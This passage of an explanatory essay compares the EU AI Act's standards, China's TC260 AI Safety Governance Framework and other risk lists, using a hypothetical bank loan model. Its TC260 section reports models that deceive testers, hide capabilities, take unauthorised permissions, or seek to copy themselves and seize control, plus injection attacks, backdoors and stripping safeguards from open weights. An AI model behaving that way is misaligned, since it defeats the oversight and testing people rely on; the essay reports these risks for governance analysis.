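Safety now includes fundamental rights, so refusing someone a loan because she is a woman counts as harm even if she is never in danger. Safety has also narrowed, because the draft standards count damage to property or the environment as harm only when it can affect people's health, safety or rights. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" has no such restriction, so a provider may have to report serious environmental damage that the risk management standard never required it to anticipate.

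The Act has no article on reliability. The closest requirement is a clause in Article 15 that says a system must perform "consistently" throughout its life. Of the two loan models compared earlier, the steady one would meet this requirement more easily than the one with the higher average. The Act sets no figure for accuracy or consistency.

Article 13 changed the audience for transparency by requiring providers to inform deployers about a system, including its accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances in which it might cause harm. If the bank had bought its model, the seller would have to give the bank all of this information. The applicant would get much less, mainly a notice under Article 26 that the bank uses a high-risk system in decisions about her.

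The 2019 guidelines treated explainability as a quality of the system, and the Act replaces this with two weaker duties. Under Article 13, the instructions must describe any technical means the system has of explaining its output, but only "where applicable". Article 86 gives a person the right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation from the deployer of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This right covers most kinds of system in Annex III, and it applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The woman with a default probability of 14 per cent could expect to learn that the score decided her case and that her debts were the main reason, but she could not demand the model's code.

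Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that data protection law entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied in an automated credit assessment. Article 86 therefore adds most when a loan officer weighs the score against other facts. No standard will define "meaningful", because the presumption described in the European Commission's standardisation request covers only Articles 9 to 15, so the courts will have to interpret the word.

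The Act retains interpretability as a requirement about a system's output. Deployers must be able to interpret that output, and the people overseeing the system must be able to interpret it correctly. This is close to NIST's sense of the word. The Act never requires a model whose inner workings a person can follow, so the bank may keep its model with several hundred inputs if its loan officers understand what "14 per cent" means and when to doubt it.

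Fairness is spread more widely across the articles than the other five dimensions. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and Article 9 adds risks to fundamental rights in general. In the earlier example of disparate impact, where the model marks down part-time workers, the data may have no ordinary defect, but a bank that takes both articles seriously should still find the problem. Neither article sets a limit on the gap in refusal rates or specifies how to measure it. Accessibility became a separate duty in Article 16, while consulting affected people became mostly voluntary. The remaining fairness requirements are easier to enforce than the 2019 version because courts already apply discrimination law, but unfair treatment that is lawful is harder to address.

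### How a legal word becomes a test

Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting the standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. A standard becomes "harmonised" in the full legal sense once the European Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows it then has a presumption of conformity. The Commission explains that, in practice, public authorities then have to prove that the system does not comply.

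CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft European standard prEN 18228, describes how a provider decides whether a risk is "acceptable" under Article 9. The provider starts from the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, identifies hazards, and estimates the probability and severity of each harm. It then compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, it adds controls, tests them and estimates the risk again. It also evaluates all the remaining risks together, and continues to collect information once the system is in use.

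Suppose the bank's criterion allows faulty income data to cause at most 1 wrongful refusal per 5,000 applications. The bank estimates that a supplier's switch from yearly to monthly figures would cause 1 in 500. It adds a check on incoming data, tests the check with deliberately altered figures, and lowers its estimate to 1 in 8,000. An auditor could repeat every step. But the draft requires the provider to set objective criteria and doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk, so a bank that had chosen 1 in 400 would have passed without adding the check.

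This may cause trouble when the European Commission reviews the standard. According to its reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission checks whether a standard is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. It also checks that requirements concern the product, not the competence of the company, but prEN 18228 has a clause on the competence of personnel. In the draft's defence, Article 9 requires a management process, and a single limit would not suit the Act's many uses any more than it would suit NIST's. The JRC also did not expect standards to prescribe specific measures for every system, though it wanted clear criteria for choosing them.

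"Traceability", from Article 12, is easier to make testable. In Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, prEN 18229-1, it means that an authority or the provider can use the automatic logs to reconstruct how a system functioned. The reconstruction must let them verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A tester could pick a refusal from last March and ask the bank to show from its logs which model version produced it.

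The draft also makes the strictness of logging requirements depend on the harm. If a harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. The Act's general minimum of six months would be too short for a borrower who loses her home in the second year of a loan. Even perfect logs would not show why the model gave her that score.

The cybersecurity draft is the most detailed. Article 15(5) lists five problems: poisoned training data, poisoned components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. For each, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, prEN 18282, sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. Other clauses cover testing, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. To test the loan model, an engineer might make small false changes to the job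 histories of 1,000 refused applicants and count how many refusals become approvals. The count could be low for an attacker who sees only the bank's decisions and much higher for one who has a copy of the model, so a test report is of little use unless it states what the attacker was assumed to know.

Under the cybersecurity draft, if a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation. This is sensible because methods change quickly, but two banks could meet the same standard with quite different defences.

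Robustness has proved harder to standardize. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argued that a system's robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand, and where it operates. For example, a loan model might be robust to missing job histories but fail in a recession. The paper found that the planned standards, which are meant to apply across all sectors, lacked this detail. It proposed adding layers of standards for particular uses, data and models.

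### The drafts and the deadlines

The trustworthiness framework originally had two parts. The first covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and the second covered accuracy and robustness. It now has five parts, but some documents still use the old scheme. In *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, Germany's standards institute, the entry for Part 2 is titled "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary is about transparency. *AI trustworthiness framework* from StandICT.eu, an EU-funded standards initiative, confirms that Part 2 now covers transparency. A guide to robustness from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, still refers readers to Part 2 for this subject, which is now in Part 5.

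*AI Act and Standardization*, a July 2026 data sheet from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, lists the wider set of standards. Only one of the main standards for the Act had been published by then, and it covers the provider's quality management under Article 17. The standards for Articles 9 to 15 are still drafts.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026 |
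| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry began on 28 May 2026; publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | DIN lists a draft edition for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | StandICT.eu gives a scope but no stage |
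| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | DIN opened its project on 4 August 2026 and lists no draft |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry began on 7 May 2026; publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development in July 2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the published standard a fundamental step towards compliance. The Commission still has to review and cite the standard before it creates a presumption of conformity.

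The work is well behind schedule. Slides held by the Council of the EU show a first deadline of April 2025 and a second of August 2026. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft that passes enquiry, the public comment stage, could skip the final vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee will address any comments from the enquiry in the next version. Providers could therefore spend some years following a standard with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

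The Commission first proposed applying the high-risk rules only once standards and other support were available (ETUC, *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025), but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set later dates instead. According to Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the rules will apply to the uses in Annex III in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI safety components in products under Annex I in August 2028 instead of August 2027. Raposo, who considers the high-risk rules excessive, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time.

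The extra time may not be enough. The bank's loan model has to comply by December 2027. If the logging standard appears on schedule in May, the Commission will have about six months to review and cite it, and the robustness standard is much further behind. Without a cited standard, the bank would still have to meet Article 15 and would have to make its own case that the model's robustness is "appropriate".

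### Acceptable risk and trust

The AI Act is supposed to promote trustworthy AI, but it requires that the remaining risks be acceptable. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* that trustworthiness and acceptable risk are different things. They reviewed research on trust in AI in the public sector and concluded that the EU had adopted a simplistic idea of trust and was overselling what its law could achieve. How much people trust a system may not match how trustworthy it is.

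Even if the bank keeps wrongful refusals below its limit and documents everything, an applicant from a district where it hardly lent for decades might have good reason to distrust it. She can infer little from a low error rate about whether the bank would treat her fairly if something went wrong, or whether anyone there would listen to her.

Using acceptable risk as the legal test makes sense because regulators can inspect risks and controls but not trust, and a test based on public trust would reward companies for good advertising. This reasoning gives less support for calling every system that passes "trustworthy". That label is even harder to defend under prEN 18228, because the provider sets the criteria for acceptable risk. An authority can challenge those criteria, but it would bear the burden of proof if the standard were cited in the Official Journal.

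### Who should make the value choices

*Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024), a companion paper by the same authors, asks who should decide what a word like "fairness" requires. If standards bodies decide, they make political choices without a democratic mandate. If they only record existing consensus, developers have to settle the hard questions. The paper favours standards that prescribe minimum tests and public reporting, so that people with the legitimacy to decide have the information they need. The treatment of acceptable risk in prEN 18228 seems closer to leaving the hard questions to developers. The bank would record its criteria in a risk management file, which the Act gives applicants no right to see.

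The Commission defends the use of standards bodies on several grounds. EU product law has left technical detail to them since 1985. Turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical expertise, much of it in industry, and companies are the main users of the standards. The Commission reviews each standard before citing it, and the European Parliament and member states can object afterwards. Anyone can comment during the enquiry. The EU also helps fund the consumer, environmental and trade union groups that take part, including an average of €1.37 million a year for the consumer group ANEC across all its standards work.

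These are strong reasons to let engineers decide how to test a model for poisoned data, but weaker reasons to let them decide how many wrongful refusals are tolerable, since expertise in machine learning does not qualify anyone to answer that. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory is harsher in *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), arguing that large technology companies dominate an opaque process and are in effect writing their own rules on fundamental rights, fairness and bias.

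The evidence on who dominates JTC 21 is disputed. The group counted 143 members of the committee and found that 55 per cent represented companies or consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). The Commission cites a questionnaire launched within the committee two months later, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half. Outsiders cannot easily check either figure. Even the committee's internal platform shows no affiliation for experts other than the national standards body that appointed them.

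Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who closed the case on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. It accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But the Ombudsman asked the Commission to use the means available to it to encourage those bodies to be more open, and suggested ways to do so.

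The Commission had argued that drafts, agendas and minutes are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that have become part of EU law. The Court has not decided whether this also applies to the minutes or the list of participants, as the Ombudsman noted in an April 2026 letter to the Commission, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

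## The Chinese list: technical flaws as inherent risks, in three versions

The American and European lists mostly name qualities that an AI system should have, while China's main list names flaws in such systems. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) publishes the list. It writes many of China's technical standards for AI and works under the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) appeared in September 2024, version 2.0 a year later, and the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. Research institutes and companies helped draft version 3.0, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the website of the state news agency Xinhua.

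The Chinese word in the title, *anquan*, means both safety and security, and the official English version usually uses "safety". The framework therefore puts hackers and false answers under the same headings. Its main categories don't reflect Khlaaf's distinction between harm a system does and harm outsiders do to it.

### Flaws, uses and consequences

Version 1.0 divides 26 risks equally between two categories. Inherent risks are flaws in models and algorithms, in data, and in the software, computers and supply chains behind them. Application risks come from how people use AI, and include phishing emails, fake news and help with making weapons.

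Version 2.0 added a third category, derivative risks, for the effects of widespread use on society and the environment. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards, gives job losses, pressure on energy supplies and threats to education as examples. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* mistakenly says that version 1.0 also had this category. Version 1.0 did mention upheaval in employment and education, but under the "ethical" risks of application.

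If the bank's loan model marks down part-time workers for no good reason, that is an inherent risk. If a fraudster uses AI to forge payslips, that is an application risk. If every bank in the country adopts similar models and the same people can no longer borrow anywhere, that is a derivative risk. The bank's engineers can fix the first problem and its fraud department can work on the second, but no single bank can solve the third.

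Inherent and application risks are harder to separate than this suggests. *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (贾, 张 and colleagues, 2026), a study of risks from large language models, also distinguishes the two, but it traces the risks to a combination of the model's internal complexity and its interaction with the outside world. For example, a model that fails in a recession already had the flaw, but the flaw harms nobody until the recession comes.

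TC260 also counts foreign export controls as an inherent risk, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. These controls are another government's decision rather than a flaw in the technology, though Chinese developers have good reason to worry about them.

In 2024 TC260 listed among its ethical risks the possibility that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. By 2026 it treated part of this risk as an existing defect of models and listed the complete loss of human control as a derivative risk.

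### From six flaws to seven

Version 1.0 lists six flaws under "models and algorithms". Version 3.0 splits that heading in two and lists four flaws of models and three of algorithms.

| Flaw | Place in version 1.0 | Place in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor explainability | Models and algorithms | Algorithms |
| Bias and discrimination | Models and algorithms | Algorithms |
| Weak robustness | Models and algorithms | Algorithms |
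| Invented output | Models and algorithms, as "unreliable output" | Models |
| Adversarial attack | Models and algorithms | Models, under injection attacks |
| Theft and tampering | Models and algorithms | Tampering under injection attacks; theft under computing facilities |
| Unreliable safety mechanisms | No entry | Models |
| Behaviour that departs from what was intended | No entry among the inherent risks | Models |

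The three algorithm flaws have barely changed. In both versions, poor explainability means that a deep-learning system's reasoning is opaque, so its output is hard to predict and engineers struggle to correct errors or establish who is responsible for them. Explainability here means interpretability as machine-learning researchers use the term. Robustness is weak because neural networks are large and non-linear, so a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. This leaves them vulnerable to changing conditions and deliberate interference.

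The entry on bias has become more useful to engineers. The 2024 text mentions poor data, personal biases that enter during design and training, and discriminatory content about ethnicity, religion, nationality and region. TC260 has since dropped the list of groups, which never included sex, and named the choice of input features and the setting of weights as steps where bias can enter. A bank that follows this entry would consider whether "works part-time" should be an input.

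Version 3.0 also gives a cause for invented output, which the 2024 text only attributes to generative AI. According to this explanation, a model has to approximate a complicated world from limited data, and a statistical judgement can never be absolutely reliable. If that is right, developers can make false answers rarer but cannot eliminate them, and users need a way to detect those that remain.

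Injection attacks are malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. The entry also covers altered weights, planted backdoors and inputs designed to cause mistakes, so it includes most of what two older entries covered.

The entry "Unreliable safety mechanisms" is new and covers the training and filters meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests. TC260 attributes the unreliability to insufficient alignment during training, so that the model doesn't properly learn the rules. According to the entry, the maker of a closed model designs the mechanisms alone, and outsiders can't easily audit them. Anyone can download an open model and remove or weaken its mechanisms, and the maker can't repair every copy. The entry presents these as separate weaknesses, but they amount to a conflict between transparency and safety, because publishing a model's weights lets outsiders both examine it and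 remove its protections.

The last new entry describes models that break rules to complete a task. They may take permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing them, hide what they can do or refuse a user's instructions. A box beside the entry alludes to reported incidents, some from 2026. Unlike the other flaws, this one can make the rest harder to detect, because a good result for robustness or bias is weaker evidence if the model deliberately behaves differently when tested.

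### What TC260 proposes for each flaw

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the pairing of specific risks with technical countermeasures as the core of the framework. In version 1.0, the chapter on countermeasures follows the headings of the chapter on risks. However, it pairs groups of risks with groups of countermeasures, so the six flaws of models and algorithms share two countermeasures.

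The first is that developers should constantly improve explainability and clearly explain a system's internal structure, reasoning, interfaces and results, "accurately reflecting the process by which AI systems produce outcomes". Taken literally, this is demanding, because it rules out a breakdown of the applicant's score based on a poor approximation of the model. But TC260 gives no method for producing such explanations or testing their accuracy. The phrase "constantly improved" also sets no minimum, so a bank that went from no explanation to a poor one could say it had complied.

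The second countermeasure covers bias, robustness and security flaws. Under it, developers should adopt secure development standards, eliminate as many discriminatory tendencies "as possible" and "enhance robustness". Those last two words are the only instruction on robustness. Like the planned European standards, they don't specify which disturbances a system should withstand, so an engineer could not turn them into a test.

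The section on data gives more guidance on bias. It tells developers to use truthful and diverse data and to filter out biased data promptly. The bank could act on this if its records contained few self-employed people. The guidance would help less with part-time workers, since every record about them may be accurate. Neither section specifies how large a gap between groups counts as discrimination.

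The group that includes invented output has no countermeasure for it. The closest one is under "cognitive" risks, where developers are to use technology to identify untruthful output.

Other countermeasures in version 1.0 are much easier to check. Developers should keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of the training set and label AI output clearly. An inspector can search a dataset or look for a label, but would have to decide what to measure before checking explainability or robustness.

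The proposals in version 2.0 were similarly uneven. To prevent a loss of control, it proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, which engineers could build. It also warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but its response was that assessment of how flaws spread from such models "should be strengthened", which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

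Version 3.0 keeps the arrangement, with a set of countermeasures for each of the three categories. After its release, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the internet regulator, said China still lacked routine professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Wang's comments appeared in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the national radio broadcaster's website. All three problems are flaws on the list, so a developer can apply a countermeasure to them today but has no standard way of proving that it worked.

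Vague countermeasures are easier to defend in this framework than in a law, because the framework covers everything from chatbots to surgical robots and TC260 can put the detail into separate standards.

### Grading the risk

Since version 2.0, TC260 has graded risks by how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. According to SESEC, version 2.0 has five levels, from "low" to "extremely serious". The grading is meant to match the strength of the measures to the level of risk.

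The three factors can support different grades. The loan model's level of intelligence is low because it produces one number and takes no action by itself. Its use raises the grade, because someone refused a loan can lose out on a home. Its scale, 10,000 applications a year, is far smaller than a popular chatbot's. The overall grade depends on how the grader weighs these factors. Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme as high-level and a bit bureaucratic, and TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt it.

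These factors are easier to observe in advance than the probability and severity of harm, since nobody has to guess how often a new system will fail. But a biased loan model and an unbiased one would get the same grade on those factors alone. The grade indicates how closely to examine a system, but the examiner still has to find the flaws. A system's level of intelligence is also a doubtful guide to risk for simple systems, because a crude points table could do great damage if every large bank relied on it.

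贾 and colleagues had AI and human experts break down real incidents into a standard format, then used a scoring matrix to sort the risks of language models into high, medium and low. This bases each grade on evidence about a particular flaw, but the method is of little use for flaws that have not yet caused an incident.

### From voluntary list to standards

No company has a legal duty to follow the framework, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, expects it to influence regulators. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the text of a television interview, Wen calls it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, and argues that a company that follows it voluntarily will also gain its customers' trust. A researcher at a state institute told 央广网 that assessment under version 3.0 combines companies' own checks with third-party verification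 and spot checks by regulators.

The more formal route is through technical standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework. Some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 called for help with a standard on grading. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States does with NIST's. Europe is working in the reverse order. Its legislators settled the requirements first, and standards bodies are still working out what they mean.

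*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, means that the standard is recommended rather than mandatory.

According to Sheehan and Singer, China has written its binding AI rules so far mainly to control politically sensitive content, with discrimination and privacy as secondary concerns. The early move on labels fits this pattern. Based on that record, the entries on illegal output are more likely to become strict rules soon than the entry on explainability.

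### Causes that are easy to see and people who are not

The Chinese list includes several places unfairness may come from, namely the choice of inputs, the weights, the training data or the people who labelled the data, whereas a list of desirable properties would include only the requirement that the bank's model be fair. Each cause needs a different repair. Dropping an input, for example, does not fix a shortage of records on self-employed people. The entry on robustness likewise gives a cause (large, non-linear networks), a trigger (new conditions or interference) and a result (wrong decisions), so a team knows to vary the conditions and watch the decisions.

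A list of flaws is weaker for judging whether a system is good enough to use. A loan model could have none of the seven flaws and still make useless predictions, in which case it would lack validity, the base of NIST's list. Reliability in the engineering sense is also hard to find in the Chinese list, because a list of flaws doesn't set a required level of performance.

Transparency is even less prominent. The opening principles of version 1.0 call for "safe, reliable, equitable, and transparent" AI, but the document doesn't list keeping people uninformed as an inherent risk. Transparency appears as a countermeasure, which is that developers should disclose the principles, capacities, uses and risks of their products. TC260 pairs this with backdoors, attacks on computing infrastructure and interrupted supply chains, which disclosure would do little to prevent. It also doesn't specify who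 should receive the information. The entry on explainability concerns people who have to fix an error or assign blame for it, so it doesn't cover a refused applicant.

Version 1.0 mentions users' rights to control, to be informed and to choose, but in connection with the handling of their data. An applicant in China who wants to know why a model's output hurt her application has to look outside the framework, to the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which entitles people to an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them.

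## Using a list to find the threats to one system

Official lists describe AI systems in general, so a bank needs to work out how each dimension applies to its own model. For each one, a team can ask what would count as a failure, what could cause it, how the bank would notice, and what would make it less likely. The causes are often the hardest to identify. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) lists causes for use in risk assessments. Steimers and Schneider work on occupational safety for Germany's statutory accident insurers, so most of their examples are machines, but much of their method also suits lending.

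### Eight sources of risk

Steimers and Schneider name eight sources of risk. Fairness, privacy, and the degree of automation and control raise mainly ethical questions. The other five affect how reliable and robust a system is: the complexity of its task and surroundings, its transparency and explainability, its security, its hardware, and the maturity of the technology.

The list leaves out safety on the view that it results from a system being reliable and robust. That view fits a robot better than a loan model. A robot arm that reliably stops before it touches anyone is safe in the respect that matters most. A loan model that maximises interest could be just as reliable and still ruin borrowers, so a bank that uses this list has to add safety as a separate dimension.

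An organisation uses the eight sources to identify hazards, which is one step of a standard risk assessment. Steimers and Schneider adapted this assessment from ISO 12100, a standard for machinery, and ISO 14971, one for medical devices. It is much like the procedure in the draft European standard prEN 18228. The probability of harm depends on exposure to the hazard, how often the harmful event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. After adding controls, the organisation checks whether they have created new risks.

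In lending, it is easy to overlook whether the damage from an error can be limited. A wrongly refused applicant can go to another bank, but the same error does much more harm if the other banks use similar models.

The preferred control is a safer design, followed by safeguards and then warnings to users. For example, a robot arm must not grab a person, but people vary so much in shape, posture and clothing that recognising all of them is hard. Steimers and Schneider suggest restating the requirement so that the arm may grip only certain workpieces, which engineers can describe completely. The bank could likewise let its model decide only on applicants who closely resemble past borrowers and send the rest to a loan officer. The model would then not have to recognise every kind of applicant it cannot judge.

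### Why opacity can make a system less reliable

Lists often present transparency and explainability as something an organisation owes to other people. Steimers and Schneider count them among the influences on reliability because engineers struggle to correct errors in an opaque model, a reason the Chinese list also gives. In ordinary software, by contrast, a developer can trace a wrong result back through the program. If a model is simple enough to read, someone can remove an input that has no causal connection with the result. Information about the model also helps outsiders reproduce its results and assess its quality.

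Suppose the bank's records include one December in which a large local employer closed, and the model has learned to mark down everyone who applies in December. An employee reading a points table would see "December: minus 8 points" and ask why, but in a model with several hundred inputs, the pattern could go unnoticed until the refusal rate jumps the following winter.

An explanation improves reliability only if somebody acts on it, and explanations have drawbacks. The points table in the earlier comparison was four percentage points less accurate than the complex model, so choosing it for reliability would make sense only if the bank expected hidden faults to do more harm than the lost accuracy. Steimers and Schneider add that too much information can confuse users. They concede that explainability may not be a main concern for a machine's safety, but they still want every safety analysis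 to include a documented evaluation of it, partly because explainability helps people work out what went wrong after a failure.

### The loan model, row by row

Suppose the bank built its model from 50,000 past loans, only 400 of which went to self-employed people. This year, 1,200 of its 10,000 applicants are self-employed. The table below applies the four questions to this model. Its figures are illustrative, and it uses "interpretability" in NIST's sense, which concerns the model's output. Several causes and remedies are adapted from general ones in Steimers and Schneider.

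| Dimension | What would count as failure | A possible cause | How the bank could detect it | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | More than 1 in 1,000 borrowers loses a home over a loan that the model approved | The model underestimates the risk for people with irregular incomes | Compare each repossession with the original score | Smaller first loans; a call after the first missed payment |
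| Reliability | Fewer than 80% of decisions turn out right in any month | The mix of applicants changes | Track accuracy each month for each type of worker | Retrain on recent loans; send unusual cases to a loan officer |
| Transparency | Loan officers do not know which applicants the records barely cover | Nobody documented the make-up of the training data | Ask ten officers which applicants the records cover worst | Give officers a count of past loans for each type of worker |
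| Explainability | In more than 5% of refusal letters, the stated reason has little effect on the score | The explanation tool works badly for unusual applicants | Change the stated factor and run the model again | A simpler model; a loan officer checks the reasons in unusual cases |
| Interpretability | More than 1 in 10 loan officers misread what a score means | The screen shows every score as if it were equally certain | Give officers sample cases and ask what the scores mean | Show a range beside each score; train the officers |
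| Fairness | The bank refuses creditworthy self-employed applicants more than 1.5 times as often as creditworthy employees | The records contain few self-employed borrowers | Compare refusals among people who would have repaid | Gather more records; give the existing ones more weight |

The first column of answers takes the most judgement because no list supplies the limits of 1 in 1,000 and 1.5. A bank that sets loose limits will find few failures. The fairness row also depends on which measure of fairness the bank chooses. Steimers and Schneider describe nine measures, some of which conflict.

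Detection is harder than it looks in the table, because the bank usually does not learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could find out by approving a small random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse. This would make its measurements of reliability and fairness more accurate, but it would also put some people into debt they cannot repay. The procedure includes a check on the controls themselves because they can create safety risks like this one. Small loans would limit the damage, but the bank would learn less about whether the same people could repay a mortgage.

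### Four hundred loans and six dimensions

The shortage of self-employed borrowers appears as a cause only in the fairness row, but it can contribute to a failure in every row.

Suppose the model gets 86 per cent of decisions right for employees and 62 per cent for the self-employed. If 12 per cent of applicants are self-employed, its overall accuracy is 0.88 × 86 + 0.12 × 62, or about 83 per cent. The bank requires 80 per cent, so the model passes on reliability even though it serves the self-employed badly. Then the bank advertises to tradespeople, and the self-employed share rises to 30 per cent. Accuracy falls to 0.70 × 86 + 0.30 × 62, or about 79 per cent, so the model fails, although it has not changed and is no worse for any individual applicant.

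Steimers and Schneider call this kind of change in a model's inputs "data drift". They distinguish it from "concept drift", in which the relationship between inputs and results changes. For example, if the government began to insure self-employed people against lost income, an irregular income would no longer indicate the same risk, even if the same people applied. More records from before the insurance began would help with data drift but not with concept drift.

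The shortage also affects explanations. A refusal letter may correctly state that irregular income lowered the applicant's score, even though the model learned that pattern from a few people whose businesses failed for other reasons. The explanation is then accurate about the model but gives the applicant poor advice.

A loan officer can also misread the score. Steimers and Schneider point out that distance from a decision boundary indicates reliability only where a model had plenty of training data. A 2 per cent risk of default is far below the bank's 10 per cent limit and looks like a safe approval. That figure may rest on thousands of similar borrowers if the applicant is an employee, but on only six if the applicant is a self-employed roofer. If the bank has not told its officers about this gap in its records, they have no reason to treat the two scores differently, and some of the loans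 they approve as a result will end in repossession.

A bank that gives each row to a different team could therefore end up with six reports and six remedies for one problem, and the remedies could conflict. The fairness team might raise the limit for self-employed applicants from 10 to 15 per cent, which would bring the refusal rates closer together. But the model would still be poor at telling which self-employed applicants can repay, so more of them would take on loans that ruin them. More records would address the cause, but they take years to accumulate, partly because the bank has been refusing the people it needs to learn about.

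Steimers and Schneider noticed this kind of overlap in their own list. They say that measures to make a system fair also make it more robust, and that others might reasonably classify fairness differently.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) addresses this problem by separating risks from mechanisms and causes. For example, worse outcomes for a protected group are a risk, an uneven distribution of credit is one mechanism by which that risk appears, and unrepresentative training data are a cause. According to the paper, many lists put all three side by side, which leaves an assessor unsure what to measure and what to fix. The bank could apply the distinction with little extra work by sorting its finished table again by cause.

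### Starting from an attacker

All the failures in the table can happen without anyone intending them. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for NIST by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), covers deliberate attacks. It classifies them partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, much as NIST's later draft on agents does. An attacker may want to disrupt a predictive system such as the loan model, make it produce wrong results, or extract private information. For generative systems, the report adds misuse, in which someone gets around the developer's restrictions on a model.

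The bank would begin by asking who might have each goal. An extortionist may want to stop the scoring service during a busy week, a dishonest broker may want approvals for clients who cannot repay, and someone in a divorce may want to know whether a former spouse is among the borrowers in the training data. The bank would then ask what each of them could get access to. The broker can submit applications and see the decisions, which would allow what Vassilev and colleagues call a black-box attack. A former employee with a copy of the model and its data could mount a white-box attack, with full knowledge of the system. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and use white-box attacks mainly to test how a system holds up in the worst case.

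A fault that is too rare to matter for reliability can still matter for security. Suppose the model approves anyone who enters a particular, rather implausible job history, and one honest applicant in 10,000 does so by mistake. In the reliability row this is one wrong decision a year, too few to notice, but a broker who discovered the pattern could use it for every client. Average accuracy is a poor guide to security because an attacker can choose the inputs on which the model performs worst.

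The method would not find the problem of the 400 loans because that problem has no attacker. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. The two methods do overlap in places. Steimers and Schneider note that a hardware fault or noise in the data might by chance change a model's output much as a deliberate attack would. A check that rejects implausible job histories would help against both the honest mistake and the broker.

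*Adversarial Machine Learning* is not meant to be complete even for attacks, a field that produced more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) argues that the NIST report's classification is complex and that its overlaps can make it less useful to practitioners. For predictive systems, model poisoning, in which an attacker alters the model itself, appears under availability, integrity and supply chain. *Securing AI Systems* instead sorts attacks by technical method and adds several that the NIST report does not cover. An engineer who has to build a defence will probably find this more convenient, but a bank that has never considered who might attack its model would do better to start with attackers' goals. The repeated entries will add little more than reading time.

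### How much of the field one list covers

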